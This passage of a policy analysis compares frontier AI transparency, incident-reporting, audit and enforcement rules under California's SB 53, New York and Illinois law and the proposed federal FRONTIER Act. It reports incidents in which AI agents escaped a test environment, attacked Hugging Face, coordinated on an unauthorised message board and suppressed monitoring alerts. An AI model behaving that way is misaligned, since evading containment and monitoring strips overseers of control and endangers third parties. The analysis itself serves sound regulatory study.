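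The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because it covers any "loss of control". But it does not define the term, and experts disagreed about whether it fitted this case. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called the attack a reason to "take loss of control seriously". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that such language confuses autonomy with a badly designed reward for a task the model had been told to do.

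A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could use Khlaaf's argument. The argument would be weak, since the bill elsewhere describes a model "evading control of such developer", which fairly describes agents leaving an environment built to contain them. A one-sentence definition would still prevent a lot of dispute.

The deadlines would have made little difference here, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. If it first had good reason to suspect its own models on 20 July, the 72-hour limit would have run out on 23 July and California's 15-day limit on 4 August. Weak monitoring can also delay both deadlines, because neither period starts until the developer knows something about the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company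 ignored or missed signs in the weeks before its disclosure that agents had escaped the test environment. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

Even if the attack had been reportable, the developer would have had to give only a date, some reasons and a short statement. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, including how hard the environment was to escape, how OpenAI detected the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. They suggest developers send a simple notice during an emergency and a fuller report afterwards. They would also give agencies power to investigate and to change the reporting rules as the agencies learn which events matter.

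SB 53 provides no easy way to change its definition of a critical safety incident. The California Department of Technology reviews some of the act's definitions each year, but not this one. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the act was "designed to be updated", but changing this definition would take a new bill.

### What the EU requires instead

The EU requires developers to give regulators more information than California does, but guarantees the public less. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of knowing that it will. The company in the example would probably have to notify the Commission early in training. It would also have to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and provide it to the AI Office on request.

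The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Signatories send the AI Office their framework and, by the time they put a model on the EU market, a model report. The report explains how the provider assessed and reduced the risks, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what its evaluations found.

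The code requires signatories to publish summarised versions of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public could therefore see less in Europe than in California, even though EU officials would see much more than Californian ones. The AI Office would probably receive the 36% figure in the example, but the code does not guarantee that the public would see it.

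The act also requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code sets deadlines by type of harm, and gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. The Hugging Face attack looks like such a breach. OpenAI, which signed the code, could still have argued that the reporting duty didn't cover a model it had not released.

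American officials might benefit from this. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. But such agreements have to be negotiated, and they would not help researchers or customers who rely on published reports.

### What developers have published since January 2026

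The larger developers were publishing long documents about their models, known as system cards or model cards, before any state required them. Under SB 53, a system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information. The most detailed cards give many scores on named tests, such as the share of hacking problems a model solved. However, developers choose the tests and decide which scores would be alarming, and a card with no scores could still comply.

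In SB 53's opening section, the legislature found that not all developers were providing "consistent and sufficient" reporting. There is little evidence yet that the law has changed this. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The best-known independent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. KQED reports that the latest edition covers nine companies. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grades reflect its own view of good practice. The finding about changed promises is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare a company's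 current document with the older version.

Developers' public accounts of incidents may also be incomplete. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by mid-November but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after outside researchers had found them.

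In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that every major laboratory faces this problem and that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it. There is some evidence of that effort. OpenAI published a detailed account of the July attack in August, and on 16 September it adopted a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Early in October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. None of the four state definitions clearly covers that discovery unless the agents' behaviour pointed to a catastrophic risk.

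These voluntary accounts contain far more than SB 53 would have required. METR counted around 1,200 agents using an unauthorised message board and 700 that joined the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. But the companies could still decide what outsiders could study. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem.

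### Are the reports a formality?

The case against the state laws is that a developer can comply fully while disclosing little. It can write its own framework, choose its own tests, summarise the results in a sentence and report only incidents that are catastrophic or close to it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach". Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

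Supporters argue that even modest reports are worth having, because readers can compare them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls SB 53's approach "structured transparency". If nine developers must each explain how they protect their model weights and one writes two vague sentences, journalists, insurers and rival companies can see the difference. Without the law, that company could have published nothing and cited commercial secrecy.

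This argument is convincing for the frameworks, which all have to cover the same ten topics, but much less convincing for test results. Suppose one developer reports that its model solved 14 of 20 hacking problems, and another writes that its model is "below our threshold for cyber risk". Readers can see that the second left out a number, but they cannot tell which model is more dangerous. The developer that published its score may get worse press, which would give it a reason to publish less next time.

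Comparison helps little with incident reports, because officials keep them confidential and the annual summaries are anonymous. If a developer has never filed a report, the public won't know whether it had no incidents, decided its incidents didn't qualify, or ignored the law. The alleged gap between 27 and more than 80 came to light because the state's lawyers could question OpenAI.

Lawmakers could make test results comparable without prescribing the tests by requiring every summary to state which version of the model the developer tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts or participants the test involved, the score, and the threshold. In the biological example, readers would learn that the model had reached 36% against a threshold of 44%, and could ask what the company planned to do if its next model did slightly better. Developers could send details that might help an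 attacker to the agency instead of publishing them.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary set the format of published reports by regulation, which might be enough authority to add these items. New York's act has a rule-making section, so its new office may be able to do something similar. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over transparency reports, so California's legislature would have to amend the act.

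## Outside audits of compliance reports

An agency cannot easily tell whether a developer's one-sentence summary of its own tests is accurate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, California might enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases.

In a compliance audit, an outside expert checks whether the developer followed its own framework. An independent verification organization (IVO), which the government licenses or recognises, instead judges whether the developer's risk controls are good enough.

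A developer with a weak framework can pass a compliance audit. The company whose model scored 36% on its biological test, against its own threshold of 44%, passes because the auditor confirms that it ran the test, compared the two numbers and had a senior manager approve the release. It would also have passed if it had set the threshold at 90%. An IVO would ask whether 44% is too high, whether the company tested enough volunteers, and whether its safeguards would stop a determined user.

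Compliance audits can make a careful developer look worse than a less careful one, because a missed monthly test counts as a deviation only for a company that promised monthly tests. Minimum requirements for frameworks, such as those the Commerce Department would set under the federal FRONTIER Act, would reduce this problem.

### The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would make every large frontier developer hire an outside auditor each year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The auditor must have experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models.

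The developer must give the auditor timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The developer can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or restricting note-taking. These rules could make a thorough audit hard, because an auditor who reads test logs for a week without taking notes will struggle to explain in detail anything the developer did wrong.

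The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework. It must describe any material deviations, explain the reasons for them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for the framework have enough authority.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary for AI Security, the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who have opted in. The bill sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a developer could hire an auditor on time and still wait a year or more for the report. A deadline of, say, six months would fix this.

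### The IVO assessment

Only very large developers, the bill's top tier, would also need an independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would review the developer's framework, management, risk monitoring and safeguards, and would cover models that only the company's own staff use.

The table follows one assessment, using invented dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2029 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
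| 17 September | Last day for the developer to tell the IVO how it will carry out the recommendations (14 days) |
| 24 September | Last day for the IVO to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate (seven days) |
| 3 October | Last day for the developer to send the Under Secretary a report that includes the opinion, and to publish a summary and redacted copy of the assessment (30 days) |
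| 3 March 2030 | Last day for the next assessment report (six months) |

If the IVO concludes between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, perhaps because the developer has given the model new abilities, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an IVO's findings or after a critical safety incident.

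IVOs would have stronger access rights than compliance auditors, because a developer's security rules for IVOs must be reasonable and narrowly tailored. OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face attack, whereas an IVO could demand whatever it reasonably needed and would have to describe any material limits in its report.

The bill does not directly require a developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The developer must say what it has done or intends to do, and faces a penalty if it fails to respond or materially misrepresents its actions to the Under Secretary. If it answers honestly that it will do very little, the IVO can call the response inadequate, but the section on IVOs sets no penalty for an inadequate response. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules could fill this gap.

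The public might not learn of the disagreement either. The bill requires the developer to publish the IVO's regular assessment reports, but not the IVO's opinion on the developer's response or any supplemental report. A favourable report from September could therefore stay on a company's website after the IVO withdrew its main finding in November. Congress should apply the 30-day publication rule to these opinions and supplemental reports too.

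The standard IVOs would apply is also weaker than it sounds. They would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings its users $20 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so the model would pass easily, even if the developer had refused to spend $10 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk. A better test would also require the developer to have taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

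### Illinois requires an audit from 2028

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the annual outside audit the most significant difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The rules on financial interests, payment, access and publication are almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act.

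The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly calls for a wider audit, though. It covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which include the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on false or misleading statements, as well as the framework. If a developer left an unfavourable assessment out of a transparency report, an Illinois auditor should report the omission. An auditor under the FRONTIER Act would have to do so only if the developer had promised in its own framework to include the assessment.

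The Illinois act covers reports of critical safety incidents in a section that isn't audited, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether a developer missed the 72-hour deadline. Legislators may not have intended this gap, because another section lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead only if that law requires audits of risk assessments and of "critical safety incident reporting". Illinois could close the gap by adding the incident section to the audit.

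Neither the Illinois audit nor the federal compliance audit assesses whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. An Illinois auditor can report that a framework omits one of the ten required topics, but not that it covers a topic badly. The first Illinois audits may also cover very little, because the state's framework and audit requirements take effect on the same day.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to displace the Illinois audit. Very large developers would get a broader check than they do under Illinois law, because they would also have an IVO. For a developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years, the new audit would be narrower than the Illinois one.

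### California regulates the auditors

Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside assessors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider applicants' technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. An IVO can accept payment from a company at market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the results. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

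The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, originally proposed a much stronger incentive to hire an assessor. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. In lawsuits over injury or property damage from a certified model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

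Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". If a model empties a payroll company's bank accounts and the company sues the developer, the developer can tell the jury that it had an audit, but the company doesn't have to overcome a presumption. The audit could even help the company if the auditor had recommended a safeguard that the developer ignored. This rule seems better than the presumption, which would have rewarded developers for finding a lenient certifier, and it still gives them some reason to commission a good audit.

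AB 1405 regulates auditors more widely. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date no one may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 uses the same term for an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

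Legislators weakened the bill's limits on auditors joining the companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could join the company the week after signing a favourable report.

| Rule | What the outsider does | Must a developer hire one? | Effect |
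|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Checks whether the developer followed its framework | Yes, if large | Redacted report published |
| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | Judges whether the risk controls are adequate | Yes, if very large | Redacted report published; imminent risks go to the Secretary of Commerce |
| Illinois SB 315 | Checks compliance with the framework and the act's other disclosure duties | Yes, if large, from 2028 | Redacted report published |
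| California SB 813 | Assesses AI risks as a state-designated IVO | No | An audit can be evidence in a lawsuit |
| California AB 1405 | Checks controls needed to comply with state law | No | Auditors must register from 2029 |

The two California laws could still affect mandatory audits. SB 53 also requires much of what an Illinois auditor checks, so the auditor of a California company might need to register in California. The FRONTIER Act would probably not displace either law, because its preemption covers obligations on AI developers, not on auditors.

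### The developer chooses and pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law, a developer picks its own auditor and can pick a different one the next year. A ban on paying for a favourable result doesn't remove the auditor's interest in keeping the client.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a pollution programme in Gujarat, India, which required many industrial plants to hire an environmental auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent technical staff to re-measure some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

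Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

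The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the main comparison doesn't show which change mattered most. The setting also differs from frontier AI. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two honest experts might disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Auditors' independence therefore matters more in AI, because a lenient opinion is harder to expose than a false measurement.

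The FRONTIER Act contains only one of these reforms. The Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to use this power on a fixed share of assessments, and the power doesn't extend to compliance audits.

The bill also requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and to report its sources of funding. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO loses that independence, or if a model it has verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards. In the second case, the IVO can avoid revocation if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out, so it has a good reason to report problems it finds.

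These rules may not be enough in such a small market. If six developers needed IVOs and three IVOs had two clients each, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its income from this work. Congress could set up a system similar to the one the Gujarat researchers used, in which developers pay into a fund and the Under Secretary assigns the IVOs. Assignment doesn't have to be random if few IVOs are qualified for a particular model, as long as the developer doesn't choose.

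### Few organisations are qualified

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI lack practices common in more established industries, such as independent auditors drawing extensively on non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. If a law requires an audit without specifying a level, the lowest could be enough to comply.

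Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers also conclude that California needs to strengthen its AI evaluation ecosystem. Experience with voluntary audits may help, as many businesses already have outside vendors audit their AI systems, according to CIO Dive. But auditing a company's use of a chatbot is much easier than judging whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

The FRONTIER Act would allow an IVO to subcontract specialised work, such as biological testing, while remaining responsible for the result. The one-year period before very large developers must hire an IVO would begin for all of them as soon as a single licensed IVO had room for one client. If no more capacity were available a year later, the other developers could not comply. The duty should start only when there are enough IVOs for all the developers it covers.

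The yearly reports on IVOs from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would also cover barriers to entering the market. The first would be due a year after enactment, before any developer had to have an IVO, so GAO could warn Congress of a shortage of IVOs but could not yet judge the quality of their work. GAO could recommend changes, but Congress or the Commerce Department would have to make them.

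### Immunity for licensed IVOs

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they assessed. Injured people and the families of those who died could sue an IVO only if its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious physical injury. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Plaintiffs would have to show that the IVO intentionally acted for a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

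There is no exception for property damage. Suppose an IVO deliberately skips a cybersecurity test, reports that the safeguards are adequate, and the model then carries out an attack that costs businesses $2 billion. If nobody is physically injured, those businesses can't sue the IVO.

The argument for immunity is that few organisations would agree to judge these models if a single mistake could lead to a claim for billions of dollars. A small non-profit could not pay such a claim and might not find an insurer to cover it. Developers would then have fewer IVOs to choose from, or none.

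Licence revocation is the bill's main substitute for lawsuits. It would seriously threaten an organisation that only does assessments, but would matter much less to a large accounting firm. Revocation would not restore anyone's right to sue, because immunity depends on whether the IVO had a licence when it made the assessment. If there were only two or three IVOs, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence and leave several developers without an assessor.

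Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at a multiple of its fee. If the fee were $5 million and the cap ten times that, an IVO could lose $50 million for careless work. That would give it a strong reason to be careful, and an insurer could price the risk.

Illinois may soon provide evidence of how much protection auditors need, because the audit section of its law gives them no immunity. If qualified firms still accept the work in 2028, the case for full federal immunity will be weaker but won't disappear, because checking whether a company followed its own rules carries less legal risk than judging whether its models are safe enough.

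## Agency reports and enforcement by attorneys general

An auditor can report that a developer broke its own framework, but it can't penalize the developer. Under the three state laws and the federal FRONTIER Act, penalties usually require a lawsuit by an attorney general.

### From a filed report to a penalty

California's SB 53 requires a developer that loses control of a frontier model to report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services if the model injures someone. The office can share the report with other officials and count it in its annual summary, but SB 53 doesn't let it fine the developer or order it to hand over test logs. If a developer fails to report, only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only large frontier developers have to pay one. The attorney general can also sue over a missing framework or transparency report, a misleading statement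 about catastrophic risk, or a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

Under SB 53, a case may depend on staff in one office noticing a problem and telling lawyers in another, which the law allows but doesn't require. Illinois reduces this risk by having developers send incident reports to both the attorney general and the emergency management agency. In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can write rules, and the attorney general brings lawsuits.

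The federal system would work similarly. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to review every incident report developers filed. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, but the Under Secretary would not have to review those reports. The U.S. House bill does not let the Under Secretary impose fines or subpoena documents, so an attorney general would have to sue for a penalty or a court order. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders would take effect without a judge's approval, but only the U.S. attorney general could sue to collect the penalty for ignoring one.

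An independent verification organization (IVO) could refer a breach of the rules on IVOs directly to the US attorney general and to participating state attorneys general. The bill doesn't give compliance auditors the same right. Their findings would reach the attorneys general only in the redacted report that the developer has to send.

Some violations would also be harder to prove under the federal bill, which bans inaccurate statements in a transparency report only if the developer made them "knowingly". California's ban on misleading statements has no such condition, so a developer that never checked its figures could be liable in California but not under the federal bill.

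### How federal and state attorneys general would share cases

The FRONTIER Act would let a state attorney general opt in to receive developers' incident reports and their summaries of risk from internal use. A similar opt-in would cover IVO reports and referrals. An attorney general who opts in could also sue over violations. Opting in would matter most in California, New York and Illinois, because the bill would probably end developers' duty to send incident reports to those states' own agencies.

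If a developer misses a deadline in March 2029 and California's attorney general wants to sue, she must first send the US attorney general and the Under Secretary a notice and a copy of her complaint. The bill sets no waiting period between notice and filing, and if advance notice isn't feasible, she can send it when she files. The US attorney general can then join the case, argue any point in it and appeal.

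If California sues first and the US attorney general then sues over the same violation, California's case stops until the federal one ends. California's claims over other violations can go ahead. If the federal judge dismisses the case without deciding it, California can resume. If the US attorney general loses, or wins a small penalty, California's claim is probably over. If the federal suit comes first, California can't sue over the same violations while that suit is pending.

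The FRONTIER Act blocks new state suits while a federal case is pending and freezes those already filed, which protects developers from fighting the same case twice. The 1998 law on children's online privacy also bars new state suits while the Federal Trade Commission has a case pending, but it doesn't freeze existing ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, a US attorney general who wanted to protect a developer could file a weak case and let it drag on, or settle it cheaply. States have reason to worry about this, given the White House's campaign against state AI laws. Congress could let a state resume its case if the federal one hasn't reached trial within 18 months, and let the state object to a settlement.

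The bill does not specify how states should share cases. Two states could sue over the same late report, and it is unclear whether they would have to split one penalty or who would keep the money. The transparency section also seems to contain a drafting error. Its bar on new state suits refers to cases that the US attorney general brings "under subparagraph (A)", but that subparagraph is about suits by states. The matching section on IVOs has the right reference. A judge would probably disregard the mistake, but Congress could easily fix it.

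### What a late audit report would cost

Suppose a large developer receives its compliance audit on 1 March 2029. It has to publish a summary and a redacted copy by 31 March, but doesn't do so until 30 April. At the FRONTIER Act's limit of $1 million per violation per day, the maximum penalty is $30 million. The developer must also send a copy to federal and state officials by 31 March. If that was 30 days late too, the government could argue that there were two violations a day and ask for up to $60 million.

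For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, $30 million is about five and a half days of sales. A judge could order much less, and the bill lists no factors for setting the amount. SB 53 at least ties the penalty to the severity of the violation.

The same delay would bring no penalty in California or New York, because neither state requires an audit. Illinois requires one starting in 2028, so its attorney general could sue over the late report.

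For California and New York, a better comparison is a transparency report published 30 days after the model's release. California could collect at most $1 million if a court treats the delay as one violation. New York could collect up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Brookings gives New York's limits as $10 million and $30 million, but those come from the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, before amendments reduced them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the limit for this delay would again be $30 million.

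A penalty cap that doesn't grow with time gives a developer little reason to hurry once its report is late. If a new model earned $10 million a day, releasing it a month before its safety report was ready would bring in $300 million, while the maximum penalty in California is $1 million. Even the federal penalty would take only a tenth of that revenue. A court order to publish the report or withdraw the model would matter more than either penalty. The FRONTIER Act expressly lets attorneys general ask for orders that enforce its duties.

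### The enforcement record

SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not announced any penalty under it.

The first prominent accusation came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against such a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law. Bonta's office has not announced any action over the claim.

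If a developer can defend itself by pointing out that its own framework is unclear, it has a reason to write an unclear one. Lawmakers could remove that reason by requiring developers to publish a clarification whenever the attorney general asks for one, and by making that clarification the standard for their later conduct.

The Hugging Face attack led to the first major lawsuit over how a developer tests its models. State emergency officials decided in August that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack, but Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the inquiry also covered other cybersecurity incidents, and the department was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the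 company disclosed the attack.

OpenAI admitted to more than 80 loss-of-control incidents, but the California Attorney General complains that the company answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI had earlier said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the Attorney General's office says it still doesn't know how large the problem is because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

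Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the state's public nuisance law. He therefore does not have to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident. He also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which could violate SB 53 as well if those policies are part of the framework OpenAI published.

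Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The penalties would total $400,000 if a judge counted only the 80 incidents, compared with up to $80 million if each were an SB 53 violation. But a judge could count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under the same law and one on false advertising, after the trial judge separately counted misleading communications about its pelvic implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it more than the penalties.

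Other states are also using general laws. At least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, the Associated Press reports. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* (Tom's Hardware).

The FRONTIER Act would leave such laws in place as long as they don't target AI developers, but it might still limit what a state can win in court. The bill bars states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that puts new obligations on developers about outside audits or incident reporting. If a Florida judge ordered OpenAI to accept an outside monitor, OpenAI could argue that the bill bars the state from enforcing that order. Congress should make clear whether "order" covers court judgments.

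In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to Congress urging it to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately. Bonta has opposed every federal attempt to block state AI laws, so he would probably support a federal law only if it let states regulate AI too.

### A warning from New York City

The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex came from a watchdog group, and OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. Enforcement that relies on outside complaints may miss most violations, as New York City has found.

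New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify job applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these documents from 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

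The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected 75% of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. By checking the same companies more carefully, the auditors found at least 17 potential violations.

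Frontier AI should be easier to police in one respect, because few companies develop it. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies are large developers under SB 53, so an official could check in an afternoon whether each has published a framework.

Even so, California could have the same problem as New York City. The state doesn't publish a list of the developers that SB 53 covers, so if a company hasn't posted a framework, outsiders may not know whether it has to. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring the Under Secretary to publish a list of registered large developers. California could add the same requirement with a short amendment.

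A list wouldn't show whether a company ran the monthly tests it promised. Someone inside the company would have to report a missed test, or an auditor would have to check. California's whistleblower protections therefore matter to enforcement, but an official still has to follow up on an employee's report.

### What agencies report to legislators

California's Office of Emergency Services is about to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents, and the attorney general must publish a similar summary of reports from whistleblowers. The office's summary could leave out the Hugging Face attack, the best-known incident of the year, because OpenAI didn't have to report it.

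Anonymity is also difficult with so few companies. If the office wrote that a developer's agents had attacked a platform for sharing models, readers would know which company it meant, but legislators would learn almost nothing if it wrote only that there had been one incident. The office could instead ask the developer's permission to describe an incident the developer has already made public.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that reporting could become a formality, because large developers have to file quarterly summaries of their risk assessments even when nothing has changed. It argues that the filings will be useful only if the office analyses and shares them. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers say that how to sort incident information is one of the design choices California has to make early. Michael Chen, one of those writers, now works at the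 office, which suggests that it is hiring people who know the subject.

### Testing the reports against a three-year sunset

Suppose Congress had added the June draft's three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act and the president had signed the bill on 31 December 2026. The table shows the latest date for each step.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 29 June 2027 | The Commerce Department issues its rules on frameworks and IVOs, and opens the incident reporting system |
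| 31 December 2027 | Large developers publish their first frameworks and hire their first auditors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) sends its first report on IVOs |
| 1 January 2028 | The Under Secretary sends Congress the first report on incidents |
| 31 December 2028 | Developers hire auditors for the second round. GAO sends its second report |
| 1 January 2029 | The Under Secretary sends the second report on incidents |
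| 31 December 2029 | The third audits and the third GAO report are due, and the act expires |
| 1 January 2030 | The third report on incidents would have been due |

Congress would have two incident reports when it debated renewal in 2029. The first would cover about six months, before most of the frameworks existed. If it listed two incidents and the second listed seven, members of Congress couldn't tell whether models had become more dangerous, developers had released more of them, or companies had learned what to report. A third report might help, but it would be due a day too late.

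Members could also read developers' transparency reports and some audits, although the second round of audits might not arrive until late 2029. IVOs would provide even less evidence. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO in January 2028, very large developers would have until January 2029 to hire one, and the first assessments might not arrive until July 2029.

Congress would probably have no good evidence on penalties. Large developers could not violate their framework and audit duties until the end of 2027, and a suit based on an audit from mid-2028 might not reach trial before the law expired. The bill doesn't require anyone to tell Congress how many developers filed late, how many audits found serious deviations, or how many cases the attorneys general brought. The Secretary of Commerce would report twice a year, but only on emergency orders. Congress could require the Under Secretary's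 annual report to include these counts, which would take little work to collect.

With so little information, members might vote mainly on whether they wanted the state laws back, as Oh's account of renewal would predict.

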